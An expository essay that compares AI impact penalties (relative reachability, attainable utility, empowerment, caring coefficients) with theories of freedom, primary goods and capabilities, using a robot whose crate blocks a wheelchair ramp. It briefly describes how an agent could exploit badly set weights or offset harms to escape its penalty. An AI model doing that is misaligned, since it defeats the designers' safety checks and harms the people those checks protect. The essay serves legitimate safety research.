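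$$V(A) = \sum_s p_s \max_{x \in A} u_s(x)$$

In 1995 the economist Kenneth Arrow also based a measure of freedom on uncertainty about future preferences. Suppose Ana is equally likely to want company or quiet tomorrow.

| Places open to Ana | Worth if she wants company | Worth if she wants quiet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Library | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Café and library | 10 | 10 | 10 |
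| Café and an identical second café | 10 | 4 | 7 |

The library adds 3 even though the café is better on average, and the second café adds nothing. This avoids the problem of the two cars.

A copy of an option can still be useful if one of the two may disappear. If each of two cars has an independent 10% chance of not starting, someone who owns both has a 99% chance of being able to drive, up from 90% with one. If the community centre had both a ramp and a lift and a robot blocked the lift, Ana could still reach the same four places, but her access to two of them would be less secure. The formula can include this if *s* also describes which options are still available.

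By Kreps's theorem, some choice of probabilities and preferences will reproduce any ranking that has no ties and places each set above every smaller set it contains. Counting the options fits the formula, because if Ana is equally likely to want each of *n* places and gets nothing from any of the others, *V(A)* is |*A*|/*n*. Nehring and Puppe's measure also fits, if each attribute is treated as something she may need. So a designer who adopts the formula still has to choose which future preferences go into it, and that choice determines how much each option matters.

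### Whose possible preferences count

People's wants often shift and conflict, which is a problem for a designer who tries to predict what Ana will want. In *Measuring Opportunity*, Sugden therefore recommends measuring a person's opportunity to satisfy preferences in general, not just the ones she actually has. In Sugden's *The Metric of Opportunity* (1998), the relevant preferences are those that a reasonable person might have in her position. An option is significant if at least one such person would prefer it to everything else in the set.

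This would guard against adaptive preferences. Even if Ana stopped going upstairs, some reasonable people in her position would still want the library most, so the robot would be penalized for blocking the way. The method also gives no weight to options that nobody would reasonably choose, such as setting fire to the library. But Sugden treats the list of reasonable preferences as given, so a designer would have to decide which preferences count as reasonable.

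The idea of a significant option also leads to a paradox, which Sugden and Peter Jones found in 1982. Suppose every reasonable person would rather walk than hop, so that walking is a significant option and hopping is not. Adding walking to {hop} should then increase freedom, while adding hopping to {walk} should make no difference. So {walk, hop} offers more freedom than {hop} and the same freedom as {walk}, which means that {walk} must offer more than {hop}. This contradicts the no-choice axiom.

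Giving up that axiom, as Sen did, removes the contradiction. In *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, Gustafsson uses a variation of the theorem to argue that freedom of choice is not valuable in itself. Even if Gustafsson is right, a low-impact agent would still have a reason to preserve people's options, because its designer doesn't know what they will want, which is the reason in Kreps's formula.

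Sugden (2010), in *Opportunity as mutual advantage*, later raised a problem for every measure in this section. Measures based on the contents of a set of options miss open-ended opportunities. For example, Ana might go up to the meeting hall and find that somebody has started a choir. A designer who listed her options beforehand would probably have left out the choir.

### Counting and random goals in impact measures

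The two main impact measures both fit Kreps's formula, applied to the robot's options. In relative reachability, each possible future preference is a wish to reach one exact state, and all states are equally likely. With no discounting and no randomness, the penalty is the number of states the robot has lost divided by the total number of states. It is therefore a version of counting. (It differs from Pattanaik and Xu's ranking in one respect, since newly reachable states do not make up for lost ones.)

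AUP replaces these wishes with auxiliary goals, which here give every state a random reward between 0 and 1. For simplicity, suppose each of the four places is one state and the robot collects a reward once, from the best place it can reach. The highest of *n* such rewards averages *n*/(*n* + 1).

| Places the robot can reach | Share of all places | Average best reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
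| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If a door locked and the robot could never return to the upper floor, relative reachability would give a penalty of 0.5. The average best reward would fall by only 17%, from 0.80 to 0.67, because a robot with a random goal can usually find something nearly as good elsewhere. Both figures follow from assumptions about which goals are possible and how likely they are. For relative reachability, the assumption is that only one exact state will do, while for AUP with random goals it is that any state might turn out to be the best.

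### Splitting one state into a hundred

The results also depend on how the designer describes the world. Suppose the robot's map divides the library floor into a hundred squares but still treats each of the other three places as a single location. The map then has 103 states instead of four, although nothing in the building has changed. If each square has the same weight as the whole meeting hall, or gets its own random reward, the penalties change as follows.

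| | Library is one state | Library is a hundred states |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, library lost | 25% | 97% |
| Relative reachability, hall lost | 25% | 1% |
| Random goals, library lost | 6% | 24% |
| Random goals, hall lost | 6% | 0.01% |

Both measures give the library and the hall equal weight before the split. After the split, a robot using either measure would give up the hall to avoid a small risk to the library. With random goals, the penalty for losing the hall is more than six hundred times smaller, because the best of a hundred random rewards in the library is nearly always close to 1.

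Applying the same measures to Ana's options instead of the robot's would not fix this, because her measured loss also depends on whether the designer counts places or possible afternoons.

A designer can undo the effect of splitting the library into a hundred squares by giving each square a hundredth of the library's weight, or by giving all the squares the same random reward. Similarly, under Nehring and Puppe's measure, the hundred squares are worth exactly as much as one if no attribute that distinguishes one square from another has any weight. But in each case the designer has decided that the differences between squares do not matter, which is reasonable if the person wants to read but not if they can only use the desk by the window.

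### The demand for a value-free measure

Turner once hoped to avoid such decisions. In an early list of requirements for impact measures, Turner asked for one that was objective and independent of human values. The main reason was that designers need an impact penalty most when an AI has failed to learn what people value. If the penalty relied on the same learned values, it could fail at the same time. Turner also thought that a reliable measure of impact on human values would be as hard to build as a fully aligned AI, since an agent that used the measure in reverse would be aligned.

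Turner's example of a value-free measure was the share of initially accessible states that are still accessible. This share depends on how the designer divides the world into states. But another requirement on the list was that an action should have roughly the same impact however the agent represents the world, and the measure fails this requirement when the library is split into a hundred squares. A designer can fix this by deciding which differences between states matter, but then the measure is no longer value-free.

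A commenter objected that people might have valued human superiority at board games very highly, in which case an AI that beat the best players would have been a catastrophe. A measure that ignored values would give no basis for deciding whether to allow it. Turner answered that people could still switch the AI off and keep playing, and that human goals do not usually fail permanently after one defeat. This is probably true of board games, but it is a claim about what people value. Another commenter gave the example of never causing an instance of extreme suffering, a goal that one event could ruin.

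In July 2020 Turner withdrew this way of grading impact measures, but the worry about shared failures is still partly valid. Although a designer who sets the weights by hand makes a value judgement, the penalty then doesn't depend on what the AI has learned about people. The weights may be wrong, but not necessarily in the same places as the AI's understanding of human values.

### When rough weights are good enough

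One reply is that a designer doesn't need the correct weights, only weights that lead the robot to act well. The gridworld tests partly support this, since five random goals were enough to keep the agent from trapping the crate.

Rough weights work best when an action removes options and adds none. Everything Ana can reach with the crate on the ramp, she can also reach with it in the storeroom. Any measure that never scores a set higher after options are removed from it will therefore penalize the ramp at least as much as the storeroom. The weights only have to make the difference large enough. In the original example, the robot gains about 0.15 by choosing the ramp. If it receives a single penalty equal to the share of Ana's options that it removes, it will choose the storeroom as long as the library and the hall together have more than about 15% of the total weight. Counting gives them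 50%, so the weights could be wrong by a factor of three without changing the robot's choice.

The weights matter much more when the robot has to trade one option for another. Suppose the storeroom is full, and the robot can put the crate either on the ramp or in front of the café. A robot that only counts options would block the café, since Ana would lose one place instead of two. But if she wants the café on 60% of days and nothing else will do on those days, blocking the ramp is better for her. Different reasonable weights can lead to different choices here, so the designer has to find out more about Ana or have the robot ask her.

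The error can also be large. Splitting the library reduced the hall's share by a factor of about 26 under relative reachability, and by far more with random goals. A designer could produce such weights by accident, by mapping one room in detail. A capable agent is also more likely to exploit them, because an agent that compares thousands of plans will tend to find the ones that do damage where the weights are too low. Weights that are good enough for a robot with two places to leave a crate may therefore not be good enough for an agent that can rearrange the whole building.

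## Preserving primary goods instead of capabilities

A designer who can't settle how much each of Ana's options is worth could instead protect the things she needs for nearly all of them. The American political philosopher John Rawls called such things primary goods, and they include rights, opportunities and income. He used people's shares of these goods to compare their positions even when they disagreed about what makes a life good. An AI that left everyone's share intact would not need to know what anyone planned to do with it.

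### The list and the reasons for it

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls described primary goods as things that a rational person wants whatever else she wants. Health and intelligence fit this description too, but he compared people only by the goods that social institutions distribute. His later works list five kinds:

- basic rights and liberties, such as freedom of thought and of association
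- freedom of movement and free choice of occupation, with a variety of opportunities to choose from
- the powers that come with offices and positions of responsibility
- income and wealth
- the social bases of self-respect, such as the public knowledge that all citizens have equal basic rights.

The 1971 book left it unclear whether the list rested only on facts about what people want. In "Social Unity and Primary Goods" (1982), Rawls also based it on an ideal of the citizen. In this ideal, citizens have two "moral powers", the ability to understand and act on fair terms of cooperation and the ability to form, revise and pursue their own idea of what is worthwhile. Primary goods are what they need to develop and use these powers. Someone who comes to doubt her religion, for example, needs liberty of conscience to leave it. *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001) says explicitly that primary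 goods are what free and equal citizens need, not whatever people happen to want.

Rawls tests principles of justice by imagining representatives who choose them without knowing the wealth, talents or aims of the people they represent. They can't favour any particular plan of life, but they know that everyone they represent needs primary goods, so they judge each principle by how securely it provides those goods.

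These goods also allow public comparison, since anyone can check what the law permits or what a job pays without asking how happy people are. In one of Rawls's examples, one person is content with milk, bread and beans, while another is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. With the same income, the second is less satisfied, but Rawls doesn't think this entitles her to more, because he regards citizens as able to adjust their aims to the means they can expect. He holds society responsible for providing fair shares and each person responsible for what she does with hers.

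### The index problem

If one person has more income and another has more authority at work, somebody has to weigh the two goods against each other to say who is better off. Rawls called the result an index, and its weights raise the same difficulty as the weights on options in an impact penalty.

Rawls reduced the problem of weighting primary goods in two ways. In his theory, basic liberties are equal for everyone and nobody may trade them for money, so they don't need to be weighed against income. He also focused mainly on the least advantaged, since he allowed inequalities only if they benefited that group. The weights therefore matter only for people with the least income and authority. To set them, Rawls proposed asking which mixture of goods it would be rational for a representative member of that group to prefer. He admitted that this still relied on intuition.

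In the 1982 essay, Rawls often used income and wealth alone to keep the illustration simple. He conceded that these two goods presumably could not settle the choice between a private-property democracy and democratic socialism, because that choice also depends on how much weight to give powers and self-respect. After comments from the economist Richard Musgrave, Rawls also proposed adding leisure to the list of primary goods, so that people who choose not to work a full day don't count as badly off merely because they earn less.

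### How far the likeness to AUP goes

AUP penalizes an agent for changing its own ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals. Its designer doesn't know the correct goal, just as Rawls's representatives don't know the aims of the people they represent. In both cases, this ignorance is a reason to protect what is useful for almost any aim.

AUP's designer can draw goals at random when choosing what to protect. Rawls considered a comparable method, surveying the religious and moral doctrines in a society and roughly averaging what their followers need. He rejected it because he wanted the list of primary goods to be fair to free and equal citizens, not a balance between whatever doctrines exist. A wish to oppress other people therefore has no influence on his list, however common it is, whereas AUP's random goals can include harmful ones.

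A citizen is also entitled to her primary goods, so she has a complaint if someone takes away her vote, even if she never meant to use it. A robot has no such entitlement to its attainable utility. Its designer protects that utility only because people's prospects may rise and fall with it, and would often be glad to see the robot's power reduced.

The difference that matters most for the crate is that attainable utility reflects the agent's own conversion factors, while a person's share of primary goods stays the same when she becomes less able to use it. AUP's formula, applied to Ana's goals, gave a large penalty for blocking the ramp. Rawls's index covers the right people, but it leaves out conversion factors, the part of AUP's formula that would have helped Ana.

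### Sen's objection and Rawls's reply

Sen objected to primary goods because of this omission. People have different conversion factors, so equal goods can give them unequal freedom. An index of goods therefore measures the wrong thing, and Sen thought it too inflexible to be fair.

Rawls replied in the *Restatement* that he had not ignored what people are able to do, since he had drawn up the list of primary goods by asking what citizens with the two moral powers need. He then divided differences between people into those above and those below the minimum ability needed to take a full part in society.

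Differences above the minimum don't change anyone's basic rights or fair opportunities. Someone with a gift for impartial judgment is more likely to become a judge, but she has the same rights as everyone else. Rawls thought that if institutions gave everyone education and a fair chance to use it, the results would be just without anyone having to measure abilities. He doubted that anyone could measure the full range of abilities in practice.

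Illness or an accident can push someone below the minimum for a time. Rawls's index covers what people can expect over a complete life, so two citizens can have the same expectation of health care even if one later needs far more of it. Legislators, who know how common each illness is and what treatment costs, would settle the details. They would treat care that returns people to normal life as urgent and would not automatically count cosmetic medicine as a need. Rawls added that a person's income and wealth can include what the government provides, such as health care and clean air.

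Rawls set aside disabilities so severe that a person could never contribute to social cooperation. He didn't deny that society has duties to people with such disabilities, and in 1982 he suggested that Sen's basic capabilities might be an essential complement to primary goods in cases of special need.

Ana doesn't fit either of Rawls's two main cases well. Her need for a wheelchair is permanent, so it isn't a spell of illness, but it doesn't stop her from working, voting or arguing at meetings. If she counts as above the minimum, Rawls replies that she needs no special share as long as institutions give her a fair opportunity. That opportunity depends partly on ramps. A legislature can require every public building to have one, but Rawls's reply gives a robot no reason to keep the ramp clear unless somebody has turned that requirement into a rule about obstructions.

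### Pogge's defence of resources

Pogge, in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?* (2002), defends "resourcist" views, which compare people by their access to resources, and argues that they can take account of much that Sen accuses them of missing. A job that pays $910 a month in Alaska is worse than the same job at $900 in San Diego once the worker has paid for heating and a heavy coat, and a resourcist can subtract those costs. A resourcist can also count public safety and the extra food a pregnant woman needs. The remaining dispute is whether a public standard of justice should adjust to each individual's natural ability to turn resources into functionings.

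A resourcist can object to inaccessible buildings without making this adjustment. Pogge considers a city whose traffic signals are visible but silent. The city treats blind residents worse than others and could compensate them with guide dogs. If the signals were also audible, justice might no longer require the dogs, even though blind residents might still find it harder to get around. By the same reasoning, a community centre with only stairs treats Ana unfairly, because its builders designed it for other people's bodies.

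Pogge thinks capability theorists are wrong to ask society to compensate people for poor natural endowments. To claim this compensation, a person has to present herself as worse endowed than others overall. Pogge imagines the letters that an office for equal citizenship would have to send, beginning "Dear Naturally Disfavored". Officials would also need to agree on which capabilities to count, how to measure and weight them, and how much each natural endowment contributes to them. Pogge doubts that even a large bureaucracy could do this fairly.

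In this defence, Pogge concedes that the representatives in Rawls's thought experiment would choose a standard that compensates for natural disadvantages, because a sickly person is less able to pursue her aims with the same goods. He still prefers a standard based on resources, partly because he rejects the thought experiment.

According to a later defence of the capability approach, summarised by the Diversity Reading List, measuring capabilities focuses on ends instead of means, deals better with discrimination against disabled people and responds properly to individual variation. On this view, capabilities are objective, so they can also serve as a public standard.

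Whichever side is right about social justice, Pogge's objections are weaker against an impact penalty, because the penalty compares each person with herself, with and without the agent's action. The robot has to work out whether Ana could reach the library before it moved the crate and whether she can reach it now. It doesn't have to decide whether she is worse endowed than Ben, and nobody has to tell her that she is. The designer still needs a list of capabilities and their weights, and still has to compare people when every available action makes someone worse off.

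Pogge also argues that the cause of a disadvantage matters, so that a woman disabled by a childhood traffic accident has a stronger claim on society than one with an equivalent disability that society did nothing to cause. Sen agreed that a theory of justice can't ignore the difference between a violation of someone's liberty and an internal illness that reduces her capability by the same amount. The baseline of an impact penalty provides some of this information about causes, because it separates what the agent caused from what would have happened anyway.

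### The crate and the index

While the crate is on the ramp, Ana has the same income and legal rights as before. Rawls counts freedom of movement as a primary good, but he treats primary goods as features of institutions and of citizens' positions in them, and no institution has withdrawn her right to go upstairs. An index limited to rights and income therefore shows no loss.

Following Pogge, a designer could add step-free access to public buildings as a resource that every citizen should have. The index would then fall when the robot blocked the ramp.

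| Measure | Ana's loss | Ben's loss | Where the robot leaves the crate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights and income | None | None | Ramp |
| Rights, income and step-free access | Step-free access | Step-free access | Storeroom, if the penalty is large enough |
| Places each person can reach | 2 of 4 | None | Storeroom, if the penalty is large enough |

On the second measure, Ben loses as much as Ana, because the index describes what the building provides, not what either of them can do in it. One advantage is that the robot doesn't need to know who uses a wheelchair. But the index protects only against obstacles that somebody has listed. If the robot dimmed the lights on the stairs to save electricity, and a member with poor sight could no longer use the stairs, the index would stay the same until someone added lighting to it.

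Rawls's index is also poorly suited to short losses because it covers expectations over a complete life. Even if it included the library and the hall, losing them for a day, about 1/22,000 of sixty years, would barely change it. An agent could also offset the loss with money. If it blocked the ramp and credited Ana with five dollars, her index of rights and income would rise, even though she couldn't use the money to get upstairs. Rawls's ban on trading basic liberties for income wouldn't rule this out, because using a particular ramp isn't one of his basic liberties.

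Primary goods do better than the robot's own options on the five tests from the capability approach. They belong to people, who have reason to value them, and Ana's share doesn't shrink when she lowers her hopes. They partly reflect which options she can combine, because she can spend the same income only once, but they don't show whether she can be in two places in one afternoon. They fail the test on conversion factors, which is the one that matters for the crate.

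### What an AI could verify

An AI could often check primary goods from records. A bank statement shows whether Ana has lost money, and the centre's rules show whether she may still book the hall. Some primary goods are harder to verify. Rawls accepted that it can be hard to tell whether institutions secure a liberty, and the same is true of fair opportunity.

To check capabilities, an AI usually has to predict what people with particular bodies, skills and helpers could do. But some predictions are easy. The robot can measure the gap beside the crate and compare it with the width of an ordinary wheelchair, which is probably easier than finding out whether the centre's hiring is fair.

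A measure that is easy to check can leave out what matters. In *The diversity of goods*, Taylor retells the story of a drunk who drops his key in a dark corner but looks for it under a street lamp because the light is better there. Taylor was criticising moral theories that keep only the goods easiest to defend or calculate, including theories of justice based on an ideal contract. An impact penalty makes this mistake more harmful, because the agent has no reason to avoid damage outside the index.

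Pogge suggests using data about functionings to find faults in a resource index without replacing it. If many people above the poverty line turn out to be malnourished, for example, something is wrong with the line or with how families share their income. The centre could similarly have its robot protect a list of rights, funds and accessible routes, then ask members with different disabilities to try to get around the building. If Ana got stuck, the staff would know the list was incomplete.

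### Institutions and single actions

Rawls designed primary goods for judging the basic structure of society, by which he meant its main political, legal and economic institutions. He left open whether primary goods suited other comparisons. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) argues that AI is now part of this structure. Algorithms influence who gets bail, welfare payments, loans and public housing. These systems profoundly affect people's lives and influence whether many separate decisions add up to unacceptable inequality over time. Gabriel therefore applies Rawls's principles to these systems.

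The index of goods is a natural target for these systems. If an AI wrongly stops a family's food subsidy, the family's income falls, and an official can see the loss without a theory of how the family wants to live. Besides preserving people's shares of these goods, Gabriel argues that developers should test such systems beforehand and explain their performance in ordinary language, so that citizens can debate them. New technology may expand the list of basic liberties, perhaps to include a right to privacy. Fair opportunity may also require an AI to counteract existing disadvantages as well as remove bias from its own decisions.

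Gabriel's standard conflicts with low impact in one respect. An impact penalty typically uses inaction as its baseline, but Gabriel compares a system with other possible designs and asks which would do the most for the worst-off. An AI that processed welfare claims exactly as they were processed before would incur almost no penalty, but it would fail Gabriel's test if another design would do more for the poorest claimants. Compensating people later might not be enough, because some designs also damage their self-respect.

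A robot moving one crate, by contrast, is outside the basic structure. Rawls didn't want principles for the basic structure to govern every decision inside a church, a family or a firm. For example, a church doesn't have to elect its bishops, although it must leave its members free to quit. Gabriel similarly holds that AI systems outside the basic structure must be compatible with just institutions but need not directly satisfy each principle of distributive justice.

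Pogge makes a related distinction when discussing Sen's parable of Annapurna, who can hire only one of three labourers to work in her garden. Dinu is the poorest, Bishanno is the unhappiest, and Rogini has an illness that she could cure with the wages. Sen suggests that Annapurna should hire Rogini, whose capabilities would improve most. Pogge replies that even if this is right, it bears on personal ethics and not on how to design a tax system. The robot's choice is closer to Annapurna's than to a legislature's, because it affects particular people and the robot can see what its action would stop them from doing. Pogge's case for resources therefore gives little reason to ignore Ana's capabilities here.

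The two levels can still work together. Rawls suggested that officials could roughly satisfy his principle about the least advantaged by adjusting a few instruments, such as the level of income exempt from tax, without consulting the principle on every question of policy. A city could likewise decide that every resident is entitled to step-free access to public buildings and require all delivery robots to keep ramps clear. The robots would then have a simple rule to follow, and the city would have to find out what residents like Ana can actually do before writing that rule.

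## Measuring an AI's effect on other people's options

A designer can give an agent a model of the people around it and penalize the agent for its effects on them, rather than protect the agent's own options or an index of goods. Some researchers have modelled how well other people are likely to fare, and others how much influence those people's actions have on what happens next.

### Penalties on other people's returns

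In an early version, the agent estimates someone else's prospects by putting itself in their position. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) puts a robot in a gridworld with a cat. Either can injure the other in a collision, and the robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it survives. The robot swaps itself and the cat in its picture of the world and estimates the reward it would expect in the cat's place. It then acts on a weighted average of that estimate and its own expected reward. Giving the cat more weight made the robot injure it less often, but the robot also took longer to learn to survive, because injuring the cat removed the only danger in the gridworld.

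This works only if both parties have similar rewards and bodies. A robot that swapped places with Ana could still lift the crate, so it would not treat leaving the crate on the ramp as a problem.

*Be Considerate*, by Parand Alizadeh Alamdari, Toryn Klassen and colleagues, avoids this assumption. The designer gives the agent a set of possible value functions *V* for others in its environment, with a probability *P(V)* for each. A value function can belong to a particular person, to someone who might turn up later, or to a group. When the agent finishes its task in state *s′*, its last reward is

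$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$$

Here *r<sub>1</sub>* is the agent's own task reward, and α<sub>1</sub> and α<sub>2</sub> are "caring coefficients". If α<sub>2</sub> is 0, the agent ignores everyone else, and if α<sub>1</sub> is 0, it ignores its own task.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested this in Craft-World, a gridworld in which two agents must each make a box and then leave. Both need the only key to the factory, and the first agent can either put the key back or take it when it leaves. Agents lose a point for each step. When the two worked at the same time and the second followed a fixed routine, the results depended on α<sub>2</sub> as follows.

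| α<sub>2</sub> | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second 90, so even a very small coefficient is enough to make it return the key. When the coefficient is above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, giving up 8 points so that the second can gain 8. In a similar test where the second agent arrived later, a high coefficient led the first to carry wood and a hammer to the factory for it, although the second could have fetched them just as easily. Raising the coefficient therefore first prevents harm and then produces favours, which go beyond the purpose of a low-impact agent.

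The paper also gives three other versions of the sum. The worst-case version counts only the lowest value that any possible value function gives to the final state. The worst-off version, inspired by Rawls, works out each person's expected return, multiplies it by a coefficient for that person, and counts only the lowest result. The third version is closest to an impact penalty, because it ignores any improvement on the state *s<sub>0</sub>* in which the agent began:

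$$\sum_V P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),\,V(s_0)\big)$$

In one test, several agents took turns playing with a doll, and each left it somewhere for the next. With the expected-return version, the first agent left the doll near most of the others. With the worst-case version, it left the doll as close as it could to the agent furthest away. With the version that ignores improvements, the first agent returned the doll to where it had found it, because leaving the doll anywhere else would have made things worse for one of the others.

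### How one person's gain can cover another's loss

If improvements are ignored and the crate leaves Ana with two fewer places, Ben cannot make up for her loss by rising above his own starting level. This seems to protect each person separately, but Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that the best plan might still be to cause some harm and do just enough good to balance it.

This can happen if a single value function covers several people. If the robot blocks the ramp but opens a shortcut worth as much to Ben as the upper floor is to Ana, the value for the members as a group doesn't change, so the robot loses no reward.

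It can also happen when each person has a separate value function, if the robot can restore something people have lost since the robot began. Suppose someone leaves a pallet in front of the café, and the only other place for it is the ramp. Three members use the building: Ana, Ben and a friend of Ben's who also walks. For simplicity, each member's return is the number of places they can reach.

| Where the pallet stands | Ana | Ben | Ben's friend | Total |
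|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (when the robot began) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| In front of the café | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| On the ramp | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Nobody rises above the starting level, so the cap has no effect. The robot moves the pallet to the ramp because two people regain access to the café and only one loses access to the upper floor. The worst-off version would leave the pallet where it is, because moving it lowers the smallest figure from 3 to 2.

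Separate coefficients for each person do not remove the conflict. In another of the paper's tests, one agent has a garden on the shortest route to the exit and loses 20 points if anybody crosses it. When the designers gave the garden's owner a coefficient of 1, the acting agent walked round the garden. At 10, the acting agent gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced a third agent to take the long way too. The paper also notes that different people's rewards may come on very different scales, and it leaves open how an agent would get a realistic set of value functions.

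### Why returns protect welfare and not freedom

In these tests, the other agents follow fixed policies, so their value functions measure how well they will do if they behave as expected. If the robot expects Ana to spend every afternoon in the café, blocking the ramp doesn't lower her expected return. If she does like the library, the robot could leave the crate on the ramp and bring her the books she would have borrowed, which might even raise her return. In Sen's terms, the robot would have protected her functionings but taken away the capability.

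A designer could narrow this gap by giving the robot a separate value function for each thing Ana might come to want, each computed as if she pursued that thing as well as she can. The library would then count even in a month when she didn't visit it. But the sum of these functions would be Kreps's formula, so the designer would still have to choose which possible wants to include.

Klassen and colleagues also tested their proposal, described earlier, to give the acting agent credit for the courses of action that others can still start. In the test, five other agents may later want to collect a package from a locked mail room, and the acting agent can leave the key in one of three places. With α<sub>2</sub> set to 1, it left the key in the nearest room, which only two of the five could enter. With α<sub>2</sub> at 5, it chose a room that four could enter, and at 25 it carried the key to a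 common area open to everyone.

This is much closer to protecting capabilities, because the agent earns credit whether or not anyone wants a package. But it still adds up credit across people, and at the middle setting, one agent lost access to the mail room because including it would have taken too many steps. The credit also depends only on whether someone can *start* a course of action. Listing "set off for the library" would not help Ana if she could set off but was then blocked by the crate halfway there.

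### Empowerment in bits

In 2005 the researchers Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment, which needs neither rewards nor a list of courses of action. The essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* quotes their reasoning. Sugar gives a bacterium more places to go, rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options, so all three bring more potential for control. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, write empowerment as

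$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A_T \mid s)} \big[H(S_T \mid s) - H(S_T \mid A_T, s)\big]$$

*A<sub>T</sub>* is a sequence of *T* actions, *S<sub>T</sub>* is the state that follows, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is an observer's uncertainty about the outcome before learning the person's actions, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The difference measures how much the actions determine the outcome. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose her actions.

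If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can bring about. With the ramp clear, Ana can end up in any of four places, so her empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 4, or 2 bits. With the crate on the ramp, she can reach only two, so it falls to 1 bit. Ben's is 2 bits in both cases. With a penalty of more than about 0.15 per lost bit, the robot would therefore choose the storeroom.

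Empowerment can also detect a loss that reachability misses. Suppose a robot carries Ana to one of the four places at random each day, whatever she tries to do. She could still end up at any of them, but her actions don't affect which one. The entropy of her location is 2 bits whether or not her action is known, so her empowerment is 0.

The logarithm makes a loss count for more when someone has few options to begin with. Losing two places lowers Ana's empowerment by 1 bit if she had four, but by only 0.07 bits if she had forty. Otherwise, empowerment in a predictable world is a form of counting and has the same weaknesses. If the library were split into a hundred squares, losing it would lower her empowerment by 5.1 bits, while losing the meeting hall would lower it by 0.01 bits.

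### Assistants that increase a person's empowerment

Researchers have mostly tried to increase people's empowerment, not just avoid reducing it. Du and colleagues describe someone who wants to get down a corridor full of heavy objects. A robot could carry her to the other end or clear a path for her to walk. They wanted an assistant that clears the path, so they added the person's empowerment to its reward:

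$$R = R_{original} + c_{emp}\,\mathcal{E}_{human}$$

The first term covers general matters such as avoiding collisions, and *c<sub>emp</sub>* sets how much empowerment counts. The first test was in a gridworld where blocks surround a simulated person too weak to move them. The assistant can move the blocks but doesn't know where the person is going. The table compares the empowerment-based assistant with assistants that tried to infer the goal from the person's movements. It shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

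| Assistant | Person in a corner | Person in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, but the true goal is missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal from every square | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

When goal inference failed, the assistant had put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither moved again. Maximising empowerment avoided this deadlock but was slower.

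Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls but couldn't see where the flags were. Empowerment takes too long to compute during a live game, so the researchers instead simulated ten random flights from each state and measured how far apart the flights ended. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot, compared with 17% with a copilot trained without the empowerment bonus. They also found the game significantly easier. They reported more control on average, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. Several said that the craft was steadier but that they had less control over the side thrusters.

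*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) uses a simpler quantity, the number or variety of states that another agent will reach within *n* steps. An observer can estimate this without knowing the other agent's available actions, which estimating empowerment requires. In one test, a helper learned to stand on a switch that held a door open, although it didn't know that the other agent wanted an apple on the far side. In a game of tag, three helpers protected an agent from its pursuers better than helpers trained on that agent's own reward. The researchers suspected this was because the number of choices changes at every step, whereas the reward changes only when a pursuer catches the agent.

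Myers, Ellis and colleagues adapted empowerment to larger worlds in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). They measure "effective empowerment", which is how much a person's current action influences later states given how she actually behaves, rather than searching for the best possible way to choose actions. A neural network can estimate it from experience by learning which future states tend to follow which actions. They tested their assistant with a simulated cook in three kitchens in the cooking game Overcooked. In the most cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91, compared with 69 when the assistant moved at random and 5 when it used Du and colleagues' method. Their assistant also beat both alternatives in the other two kitchens, by smaller margins.

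They also proved a link between effective empowerment and reward. If the assistant looks far enough ahead,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

where *J* is the reward the person collects on average and β is how reliably she chooses better actions over worse ones. High empowerment therefore guarantees at least a certain average reward. The proof assumes that she could reach any state given enough time and that her goals are drawn evenly from all possible rewards over states. This is much like the random goals in AUP, and the guarantee is for the average goal, which may not be anything like the goal she has.

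### When the measure follows a person's habits

Effective empowerment is easier to estimate, but it brings back the problem of adaptive preferences. Suppose Ana used to visit all four places equally often and waited in the café whenever she couldn't get upstairs. After a month with the crate on the ramp, she divides her time equally between the café and the post room and no longer tries to go up.

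| Measure | Ramp clear | Crate on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, whatever her habits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Effective empowerment with her old habits | 2 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Effective empowerment with her new habits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Once Ana has given up, clearing the ramp doesn't raise her effective empowerment, so an assistant that maximised it would have no reason to move the crate. Franzmeyer and colleagues' measures have the same flaw because they also depend on what the other agent usually does. The original definition avoids this by taking a maximum over everything Ana could do, but an AI would then need to know her possible actions.

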